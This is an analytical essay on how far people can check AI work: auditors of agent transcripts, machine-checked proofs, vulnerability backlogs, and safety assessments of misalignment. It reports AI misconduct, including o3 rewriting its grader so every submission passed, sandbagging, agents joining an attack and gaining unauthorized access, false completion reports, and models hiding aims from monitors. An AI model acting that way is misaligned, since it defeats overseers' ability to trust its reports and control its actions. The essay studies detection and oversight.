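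The investigators had limited means of catching such errors. They had six days, and their analysts produced over a thousand pages of text. At 500 words a page, one person could read a thousand pages in about 33 hours, but would still need to check whether the analysis was true. If each page had one claim worth checking and each check took 15 minutes, that would take 250 hours, more than the three investigators' combined time on site.

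Checking a random sample takes much less time. A hundred claims would take 25 hours, and if all of them were correct, the investigators could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of all the claims were wrong. A sample of the same size would be enough even if the analysis were ten times as long. But checking claims wouldn't reveal an important exchange between two agents that every analyst had overlooked, because there would be no claim about it.

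Relying on summaries can also influence what investigators believe, and they acknowledge that the analysts' biases have probably affected their impressions. Similarly, people auditing shopping chatbots in Park and colleagues' study often accepted an agent's assessments with few changes. The investigators also acknowledge that they had no protection against analysts that tried to deceive them. Running more copies of a deceptive model would not help, because the copies could all omit the same thing. Investigators could plant transcripts with known misconduct to see whether the analysts report it, but a deceptive model that recognized the planted cases could report only those.

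These problems affect some findings more than others. Software can count the messages on a board, and a person can read a quoted passage to see what reason an agent gave for joining the attack. But the estimate that about 60% of messages at the height of the attack concerned Hugging Face is accurate only if a model classified them correctly. Outsiders can check less than the investigators could, because OpenAI limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version has more than a hundred.

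Greenblatt half-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation" because it depended so heavily on AI. Albergotti goes further, arguing that the idea of using AI to counter dangerous AI got a real test and "came up short". That seems too harsh on the investigation, because three people could not have produced a comparable account in four weeks by reading the logs themselves. His criticism is fairer if it is about how far others can rely on the result. Nobody knows what share of the analysts' claims were wrong or how much they missed, and nobody can work it out from this incident because there is no correct account to compare theirs with.

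### Testing auditors against human labels

Estimating error rates requires transcripts that people have already judged. In October 2025, METR published a collection of these called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). It contains logs of advanced models working on METR's own benchmarks, and human reviewers labeled part of it for misconduct. METR then tested how well AI auditors could find the same cases.

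A year later, Hall and Thompson repeated the test with two of the models METR had used (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They looked at reward hacking, which here means cheating on a benchmark task, and sandbagging, which means deliberately hiding an ability.

An auditor's detection rate means little without its false-positive rate, because an auditor that flagged every transcript would catch all the misconduct. When an auditor rates how suspicious each transcript looks, lowering the cutoff for raising a flag catches more misconduct but also flags more harmless work. Hall and Thompson compared the auditors at a false-positive rate of 5%, where the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

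According to *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, OpenTools' summary of the study, GPT-5 detected about 98% of reward hacking cases, while detection rates for sandbagging ranged from 71% to 81%. GPT-5 came out in 2025, and a newer, more expensive auditor could barely improve on its result for these reward hacking cases. There is more room for improvement on sandbagging.

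Some of the cheating was easy to recognize. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, had to write a system for solving a programming contest problem. It discovered that it shared a software library with the program that graded it, and changed the grading function so that every submission would pass. It wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would now give it 100%. All the auditors flagged this. They missed some subtler misconduct, and a model that cheats without writing down its plan would leave them less evidence.

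The sandbagging result is harder to apply to real use because researchers typically produced those transcripts by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing the instruction from its reasoning. A model that hid its abilities without being told to might leave different or fewer traces. MALT can't show whether the auditors would do better or worse than 80% on such a model.

The human reviewers who labeled the transcripts may also have missed some misconduct. If an auditor flags misconduct that they missed, the test counts it as a false alarm, so the true false-positive rate may be somewhat lower than the measured one. If the auditor misses it too, the test counts the transcript as correctly cleared.

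Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both models refused to assess the logs. The researchers suspect a different prompt would have solved the problem, but they kept METR's wording almost unchanged so that the results would be comparable. Because of refusals like these, people may have to rewrite the prompt when they switch to a newer auditor model. They may then have to measure the error rates again, because the old rates apply to a different model and prompt.

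High detection rates on MALT are consistent with the analysts' poor performance in the Hugging Face investigation because the tasks were different. For MALT, an auditor had to decide whether a single transcript contained a known type of misconduct. Wijk and colleagues asked open questions about hundreds of agents that had influenced one another and whose transcripts often ran to millions of tokens. An auditor could correctly flag nearly all of those transcripts for misconduct and still give a misleading explanation of what the agents were trying to do.

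### Reviewing a million transcripts

Even a 5% false-positive rate creates a lot of work when misconduct is rare. Suppose a developer has a million transcripts, of which 2,000 contain misconduct. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the ExploitGym runs alone, so a million is not extreme for a large developer. An auditor that catches 80% of the misconduct would find 1,600 cases, but it would also flag 5% of the 998,000 harmless transcripts, or about 50,000.

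If a person needs half an hour to review each of the 51,500 flags, the review takes 25,750 hours, or about 13 person-years, and costs nearly $2.6 million at $100 an hour. Of those flags, 97% turn out to be harmless. Half an hour is optimistic for long transcripts because it assumes that the auditor identifies the suspicious passage and that the reviewer can understand it without reading the rest. Reading an average transcript from the Hugging Face incident in full would take 46 hours.

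The table shows how much work remains if the false-positive rate falls and the auditor still catches 80% of the misconduct.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,900 | 3% | 12.9 years |
| 1% | 9,980 | 14% | 2.9 years |
| 0.1% | 998 | 62% | 8 months |
| 0.01% | 100 | 94% | 5 months |

Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% saves ten person-years, while cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% saves only about three person-months, because by then reviewers spend most of their time on real cases. A team can't get these savings by raising the cutoff on the same auditor, since the auditor would then catch less than 80% of the misconduct. The team needs an auditor that better distinguishes misconduct from harmless transcripts.

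OpenTools gives a much more manageable-sounding ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches, but this ratio depends on how common misconduct is as well as on the auditor. An auditor with a 5% false-positive rate would produce it if about one transcript in 30 contained misconduct. If only one in 500 does, as in the example here, the auditor would need a false-positive rate of around 0.3%, even if it caught every case of misconduct.

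A second AI reviewer can remove many of the false alarms before a person sees them. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it reduces the 49,900 false alarms to about 2,500. People then need just under one person-year to read the remaining 3,775 flags. At 100,000 tokens per transcript and $8 per million tokens, the first pass over all one million transcripts costs $800,000, while the second costs only about $41,000 because it covers only the flagged transcripts. These figures exclude the cost of the reviewers' output. The second review saves nearly $2.4 million of human time.

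Adding the second reviewer saves reading time but means more misconduct is missed. The reviewer wrongly clears a fifth of the 1,600 real cases the first auditor flags, so the two together catch 1,280 and miss 720, while the first auditor alone misses 400. Making the second reviewer more cautious about clearing cases reduces this loss. If it kept 95% of the real cases and 20% of the false alarms, the two would catch 1,520, but people would need 2.9 years to read the cases it kept.

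Independence between the reviewers' errors is also a strong assumption, because a harmless transcript that looks suspicious to one model will often look suspicious to another, especially one with similar training. If the second reviewer wrongly confirmed half of the false alarms, human review would still take 6.6 years. It would be worse if both reviewers were too lenient, because the second would clear real cases and nobody would look at them again. The second analyst was too lenient in this way about the stolen credentials.

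A team that can't spend 13 person-years reading every flagged transcript can still read the most suspicious ones first. In 1,000 hours, it could read 2,000 of the 51,500. If the auditor ranked the flagged transcripts no better than chance, the team would find about 62 real cases, and with a perfect ranking it would find all 1,600. Testing how well auditors rank their own flags would therefore be useful to any team that can't read them all.

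### Measuring how common misconduct is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of misconduct, but appear extremely useful for estimating how common it is. An estimate can tolerate individual mistakes as long as a team knows how often they occur. If *f* is the share of transcripts flagged, *s* the detection rate and *q* the false-positive rate, the share that contains misconduct is

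π = (f − q) / (s − q)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.15% of the transcripts, which gives the correct value, π = (5.15 − 5)/(80 − 5) = 0.2%, without a human reading any of the flagged transcripts.

The formula is much more accurate when misconduct is common than when it is rare. Suppose the false-positive rate is really 5.1%, but the team believes it is 5%. The estimate then rises from 0.2% to 0.33%, two thirds too high. If 10% of the transcripts contained misconduct, the same mistake would change the estimate only from 10% to 10.1%. To measure the false-positive rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label nearly 50,000 harmless transcripts, which is as much work as reading all the false alarms.

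Having people read a random sample of the flags is more efficient. Reading 1,000 of them takes 500 hours and should turn up about 31 real cases. Scaling up to all 51,500 flags and allowing for the 20% of cases that the auditor misses gives an estimate of about 2,000 cases of misconduct, with a 95% range of roughly 1,300 to 2,700. If the developer had 100 million transcripts with the same share of misconduct, the sample would still take 500 hours and give the same relative precision. Measuring prevalence is therefore a compute-purchasable task, because more compute would extend the estimate to more agent activity without more human hours.

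Smaller samples are enough for rougher questions. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to one coordinating agent. With so few agents sampled, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%, but even at 15% the coordinator had considerable reach.

The estimate from sampled flags still depends on the detection rate. If the auditor catches 40% of real misconduct instead of the 80% it caught in tests, the true total is twice the estimate. To measure the detection rate directly, people would have to look for missed cases among the transcripts that the auditor cleared. The example has 400 missed cases in about 948,000 cleared transcripts, so a person reading at random would need around 1,200 hours to find one. Planting transcripts with known misconduct takes far less work, but it measures detection only for the kinds of misconduct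 that people thought to plant.

An auditor too noisy to judge individual cases could still have drawn attention to something as large as the Hugging Face incident. Suppose OpenAI had run 30,000 agents and normally expected about 1,500 false flags. If 700 of those agents had taken part in an attack and the auditor had an 80% chance of catching each one, the total would have risen to about 2,025 flags. Chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 75, so the increase would have been a good reason to investigate, provided the usual false-positive rate held for that benchmark. A single agent that did something equally serious on its own would have added at most one flag, which is too small a change to notice.

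## Software security: machine-checked proofs and flaws that wait to be fixed

When an AI auditor flags a transcript, a person usually has to confirm that something went wrong. In software security, a machine can confirm some claims by itself, because engineers can state certain properties of a program precisely enough to prove them. But people still have to check and act on many other claims, and in 2026 AI models produced these faster than people could handle them.

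### What a proof checker does

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. The proof covers every input within its stated limits, whereas a test checks only some inputs and can miss faults triggered by others.

A person or an AI model writes the proof in a formal language such as Rocq or Lean. The proof checker, a fairly small program, tests whether each step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results under a small, fixed set of rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proof writing one of the best uses of language models. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again, which uses compute but no human time.

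Nobody has to read a formal proof that passes a computer's check, because its style and length don't affect whether the conclusion follows. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took people months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a formal proof of the same theorem in 11 days. A computer checked all 13 million lines, which would take a person 18 working years to read at ten seconds a line.

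### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies the same approach to ordinary software. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal verification company, on 123 open-source libraries (code that anyone can build into other programs). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

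The team turned existing fuzz tests into properties to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof had to show that a compiled test program would exit normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them. Where a bug made the property false, Claude could patch the code and prove the property for the corrected version.

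The project took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*), and reading them at ten seconds a line would take 250 working years. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

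### Why seL4 took 20 person-years

People often use seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware), to measure how much labor verification used to take. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the work at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C code. Even if the library project's 15 named authors had all worked on it full time for four weeks, the total would have been only a little over one person-year.

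But the two teams proved very different things. To prove that the kernel meets a detailed specification, the seL4 team had to write that specification and work out which internal rules the code always follows. The other team proved that code doesn't crash, a simple property that suits almost any program, and the fuzz tests had already shown where to apply it.

A fairer comparison is with xv6, a teaching kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified it with AI agents in 102 days, as described in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). If both researchers worked on it throughout, they spent about 0.6 person-years on 6,657 lines of code. That is about 1/27 of the labor per line that seL4 took, although the two proofs don't cover the same properties.

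| Project | What the proofs cover | Who stated what to prove | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | A kernel's full specified behavior | The team | 20 person-years |
| xv6 | A kernel's integrity and the output of some commands | The researchers, with agents' help | About 0.6 person-years |
| 123 libraries | No crashes in 239 test programs | Authors of existing fuzz tests | A few weeks, team size unclear |
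| lf-lean | 1,276 textbook statements | The textbook's authors | About 2 person-days |

The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of code, ten times as many as seL4's. The researchers didn't have to inspect the proof, but they had to plan it and help design its intermediate specifications. Their prompts to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

People save the most time when someone else has already written down what to prove. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes translating a textbook's statements and proofs from Rocq to Lean in about two person-days instead of an estimated 2.75 person-years, a saving of more than 300-fold. Nobody had to decide what the statements should be, because the textbook already contained them.

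### What people still have to judge

A checked proof can still give false confidence if it proves the wrong property or relies on an incorrect model of the computer. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) points out that the definitions, the model of the computer and the checker all need outside review, even though the proofs do not.

Anthropic's proofs assume a single-threaded program running under a model of Linux on a RISC-V chip. Most deployments use other chips, especially x86. Eight days after Anthropic published its work, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof about a whole x86 program, produced with AI models and expert guidance. Chip models can also contain mistakes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a mistake in the RISC-V model they used, a model that the organization behind RISC-V has adopted.

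Choosing the property to prove is often harder than describing the machine. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with flaws that break unwritten rules for how software should work and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a banking program could be proved never to crash and still show one customer another customer's balance. To rule out this flaw, someone first has to state who may see which balance.

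A published standard can sometimes supply the missing statement. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the zlib compression code in Linux follows its public specification. Most software has no specification this complete. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications, building models and choosing assumptions.

Even specialists can leave gaps when they verify software. In October 2025 Succinct Labs announced an effort to verify all the core chips of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computer ran a program correctly. In a later review, Gunton described known limitations of the result and further gaps that had only recently been found. Keles worries that such gaps will become harder to catch. When a proof took years, researchers staked their reputations on it and their peers studied it closely, but reviewers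 can't give that attention to proofs that AI models produce in bulk.

Compute can therefore replace human labor in writing proofs, but deciding what to prove is still mostly limited by labor. The same is true after release. A proof may need repair whenever the program changes, and *please measure verification burden* separates this ongoing work from the work of writing the original proof. Agents can make the repairs unless the update changes what the program is supposed to do. Then a person also has to revise the property being proved.

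### How many flaws are waiting

AI models also search for vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could exploit, without trying to prove anything about the rest of the program. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos models for this purpose. Anthropic itself reports some of the flaws in open-source software and lists them in a public ledger.

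On November 2, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, the people who look after each project's code. On these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. The counts come from an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, described in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

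The true share is probably higher. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) found that Anthropic's dashboard lists released fixes for 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws (12%), whether or not the maintainers had replied to the report. More than half of the ledger's valid entries were new since September, so some maintainers may have had little time to respond. Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft found and fixed in their own products.

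The total number of known flaws has also risen sharply. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 entries added to CVE, the main public catalog of vulnerabilities, between the start of 2026 and November 9, nearly twice the roughly 48,000 added in all of 2025. Only 442 of the 2026 entries trace back to Anthropic, so Glasswing accounts for very little of the increase.

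### One flaw from discovery to installation

If a model finds a flaw in a small library that volunteers maintain and thousands of products use, five things have to happen before those products are safe from that flaw.

| Step | What it involves | Can compute buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Finding code that an attacker might exploit | Yes |
| Confirmation | Showing that the flaw is real and how serious it is | Partly |
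| Disclosure | Telling the maintainers privately and agreeing on timing | Only the writing |
| Repair | Writing, reviewing and releasing a patch | Partly |
| Installation | Updating every affected product | Only some of the testing |

Models have improved fastest at finding flaws. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

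**Confirmation** is easy to automate if the flaw causes a crash, because a computer can run the software on the input that triggers the crash. Someone who knows the software may still have to decide whether an attacker could reach the flaw, or whether odd behavior is a flaw at all. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws and described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity".

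The queue of vulnerability candidates awaiting external review is growing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that the number of externally reviewed candidates rose from 5,008 on August 26 to 6,376 on November 2, or about 20 a day. At that rate, reviewing the other 31,590 would take more than four years. By VulnCheck's figures, nearly 12,000 new candidates arrived in about two months.

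Reviewers judged 94.2% of the candidates they examined to be valid, and Anthropic now skips the review for maintainers who ask to receive everything. The results at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, are discouraging. Of 34 reports that curl published, its maintainers rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, so 76% of the reports with a verdict were not vulnerabilities. Curl is heavily tested and may not be typical, and Anthropic's measure of validity includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. But skipping the review saved no labor at curl, because its maintainers had to do the checking instead.

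Coordinated disclosure gives maintainers time to fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts that time from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic reasons that if one model can find a flaw, others soon will too. An agent can write thousands of reports in a day, but maintainers still have to answer them, so Anthropic agrees on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch.

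Repairing flaws is harder to hand over to models than finding them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious and complex flaws under a range of instructions. The models seldom closed every route to the flaw without changing something else. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added checks that passed the tests but left the cause in place.

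Proofs could make some of these patches much easier to trust. If a patch blocks only some of the routes to a memory error, an attempt to prove that the program can't crash this way will fail. But a successful proof doesn't rule out that the patch changed how the program behaves for ordinary users, which Mierczuk and colleagues sometimes saw, so a maintainer still has to check for that.

Installing a fix can take longer than any other step. Flaws that attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October 2026. Agents can test an update before a company installs it, but they can't persuade a hospital to take a machine out of service for the update. Anthropic acknowledges that flaws in critical infrastructure can't always be resolved within its new deadlines.

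### Whether the backlog will last

Anthropic remains optimistic that AI will help defenders find and fix flaws faster than ever, and there are good reasons to expect the backlog to shrink. The patching study began in May 2026, and newer models have since replaced the two it tested. Many of the flaws now being found are also old ones that nobody had time to look for, and maintainers need to fix each one only once.

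Repair is already much faster where one organization controls the code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives the total for the company's own systems, compared with 629 patched flaws in outside projects. The comparison is rough, since an internal "issue" may be much less serious than a reported vulnerability, but Anthropic can patch its own code without having to persuade a volunteer to review the fix.

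Better reports might help too. KIberblick, which runs its own AI-assisted search, says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported to 15 projects. It averaged eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's seven and a half, so the number of reports alone doesn't explain the difference. KIberblick attributes its fix rate to checking every finding and including evidence maintainers can reproduce. But it may also have chosen more responsive projects, and its method uses human checking, which Anthropic is short of.

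Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* suggests a more lasting solution, where developers use proofs that take little effort to produce to rule out whole classes of flaws before release. This would work best for new code and for properties that are easy to state. Meanwhile, better models will keep finding subtler flaws in old code, so the backlog will probably clear first in software that its owner can patch and update directly, and last in volunteer projects and equipment that is hard to take offline.

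### What carries over to AI models

Developers can prove properties of the software that confines an AI model without defining safe behavior for the model itself. The xv6 proof, for example, shows that no program running in a sandbox can corrupt the kernel, even an unverified one. A similar proof could strengthen the isolation around AI agents, which failed before the attack on Hugging Face. It would also need to rule out one program leaking information to another, which the xv6 proof doesn't do. Even then, it wouldn't stop an agent from misusing a password it was allowed to read.

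There is no agreed formal definition of honesty or safety for a model, so a proof checker can't verify either. Keles notes that even in ordinary software, correctness becomes harder to define closer to the user. Engineers can say exactly what a database should do, but not what makes a user interface good, and a chatbot's advice to a worried user is much more like the interface.

Checking a model's behavior is therefore closer to handling the flaws in Anthropic's ledger than to proving that a library won't crash. Agents can produce suspected failures in bulk, but people often have to decide which ones are real, and a repair can damage something else. For example, when Anthropic's automated alignment researchers fixed misconduct in small models, the fixes made the models worse at following instructions. But installing a fix may be easier. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can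 replace it for every customer at once, though it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

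## Safety judgments and research that are hard to check

Anthropic claims that severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. A proof checker can't test this claim, so people have to read the evidence and decide whether it supports "very unlikely". Much alignment research needs the same kind of judgment, and agents can already produce more of this research than people have time to judge.

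### What METR had to judge

The claim comes from Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 risk report, which covers its models from February to July and is summarized in the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the misalignment chapter, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that their known misalignment would do little harm. If a model had pervasive, unnoticed misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

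Compute could strengthen some of these claims more than others:

| Claim | What more compute could add | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | More attempts to draw out hidden abilities | Whether a model could hold back every time |
| Unknown severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | More simulated audits and wider searches of transcripts | Whether these would expose a model that hid its aims |
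| Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment | More simulated attacks on monitors and sandboxes | Whether a real attack would resemble the simulated ones |
| The threat modeling is sufficient | Suggestions for missing threats | Whether the list is now complete |

Anthropic has searched transcripts on a scale that people could not match. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. The scan relied on an agent's search, which missed some relevant transcripts. Staff noticed this in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident in the missed transcripts.

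Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged, finding no further incidents of similar severity. Human reviewers spending half an hour on each would have needed 2,300 working years. But the initial scan would not have flagged a model that hid its aims without using the internet, so the search adds much less support to the claim about unknown misalignment than its size suggests.

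In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment chapter for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of alignment training and safeguards.

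Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their reason for agreeing may not last. A more capable model would weaken it, even if that model were as well aligned as its predecessors. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities will change suddenly with scale as one limitation of its argument.

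More compute would have helped little with the review itself, since the reviewers had a document to assess and no transcripts to search. A model could have looked for contradictions in the text, and Anthropic did include Claude's review of the assessment. It was harder to judge whether Anthropic's tests would find serious misalignment if it existed. METR (2026) had disagreed with Anthropic about this in March, when it reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. They disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, given that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested.

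Better access didn't settle how far AI was automating Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about what it showed overall.

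Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them, so running the existing tests more often would not have helped much either. Anthropic's rating therefore depended more on judgment, which METR has not always accepted. In May, METR (2026) found that the equivalent chapter of the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

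### How more research could lead to a worse decision

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that agents could make safety assessments less reliable even if none of the agents is scheming, which here means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The four researchers, all at the UK AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to align the next. Their argument has five premises:

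1. The plan must end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is scheming. The estimate has to be both low and accurate.
2. Making that estimate requires judgments that have no clear criteria for success and that people get wrong in systematic ways.
3. Agents that learn from human judgments will make errors that people tend to miss.
4. Such errors will be harder to find than those of human researchers, and more of them will have a common cause.
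5. Developers can't safely learn from a wrong assessment, because they might release a dangerous agent before they discover the error.

If all five are true, agents could produce a large body of research that passes human review and still leads a developer to release a misaligned model.

Some tasks are easy to supervise even without clear criteria. People agree on whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't write down the rule they use. Judging what an experiment implies about a future model's motives is much harder. Developers can't put a possibly dangerous model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they use stand-ins such as honesty tests. Someone then has to decide how much to infer about the model from a good result.

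Human assessments already contain errors of this kind, which can occur without an agent deceiving anyone. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company revised one of its earlier ratings for chemical and biological weapons after it found a gap in its classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous requests. The gap had lasted eleven months.

As evidence that agents make errors, Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents made many errors, but they are weak evidence about errors that nobody notices, because researchers could count only the errors they caught. Newer models may also do better on such tests, as GPT-6 Astra did when OpenAI gave it the chance to take a shortcut.

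The case for the fourth premise is more theoretical. Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones the judges overlook. Agents can also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the test to the model under study, a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make.

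Agents also produce far more work, which pressures reviewers to read quickly. The agents may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow. Once agents design the measures as well as the methods, errors could spread further, because every later study that optimizes a flawed measure inherits the flaw.

These are good reasons to expect trouble, but nobody has measured whether agents' research contains more undetected errors than human research after the same review. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with help from agents. The experiment could compare review methods, although deliberately hidden errors may differ from the ones agents make by accident.

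The fifth premise may be the easiest to dispute, because in most sciences later work corrects mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, but experiments and a better theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that this process usually works, but point out that physicists could be wrong about the aether without endangering anyone.

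So far, AI developers have been able to learn from mistakes too, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. If future failures also start small, developers can correct an optimistic assessment before it leads to a catastrophe. Bowkis and colleagues worry that a sufficiently capable model could avoid small failures while it prepares for a large one, and experience with weaker models can't rule that out.

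### Ten studies that share an assumption

Even if each study is sound on its own, combining their results can lead to the wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. All ten might depend on the same theory of how models acquire their character, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten is undermined.

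Suppose a developer initially puts the probability that the agent is scheming at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Ten studies then all come out well, and each good result is twice as likely from an honest agent as from a scheming one. If the studies are independent, each one halves the odds, and together they reduce the probability to 0.02%.

Now suppose there is a probability *w* that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would do as well as an honest one in every study. After *n* good results, the odds of scheming are

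odds = ¼ × [(1 − w)/2^n + w]

The term with 2^*n* shrinks as studies accumulate, but the *w* on the right never does.

| Good results | Independent studies | Shared theory, *w* = 1% | Shared theory, *w* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.2% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.27% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 0.25% | 2.4% |

If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, the true probability after ten studies is about 100 times what a developer would calculate by treating the studies as independent. If each study cost $1,600, roughly the price of a full run in Chen and colleagues' experiment, another 90 would cost $144,000 and reduce the probability only from 2.46% to 2.44%. One equally informative study that didn't depend on the theory would reduce it to about 1.2%. This is the same problem as systematic error in test runs, but it affects whole studies.

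Anthropic's claim about unknown misalignment has a similar structure. It rests on four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and the results of the alignment assessment. Anthropic rates severe and pervasive misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each argument alone, and as "very unlikely" on all four together. The stronger conclusion makes sense if the arguments can fail separately. But if Anthropic's tests miss a certain kind of misalignment, they may have missed it in the earlier models too, which would weaken both the argument from earlier models and the one from the alignment assessment.

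Safety engineers sometimes draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing the technique. But a developer can include only the connections it knows about, and some may be hard to see because they involve groups of papers in which no two appear related. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed models couldn't do this would become unreliable at the same time.

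Asking an agent to pick a few key papers simplifies the calculation, but the developer then has to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an agent condense a large collection into a few new studies. A separate agent would score the new studies by trying to predict the original conclusions from them. This would replace most of the human reading with compute. But if the original papers shared a mistaken theory, the new studies could reproduce the mistake and still get a perfect score.

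### Whether agents can learn to judge

Developers could avoid much of this problem if agents became reliable judges of research themselves. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train them.

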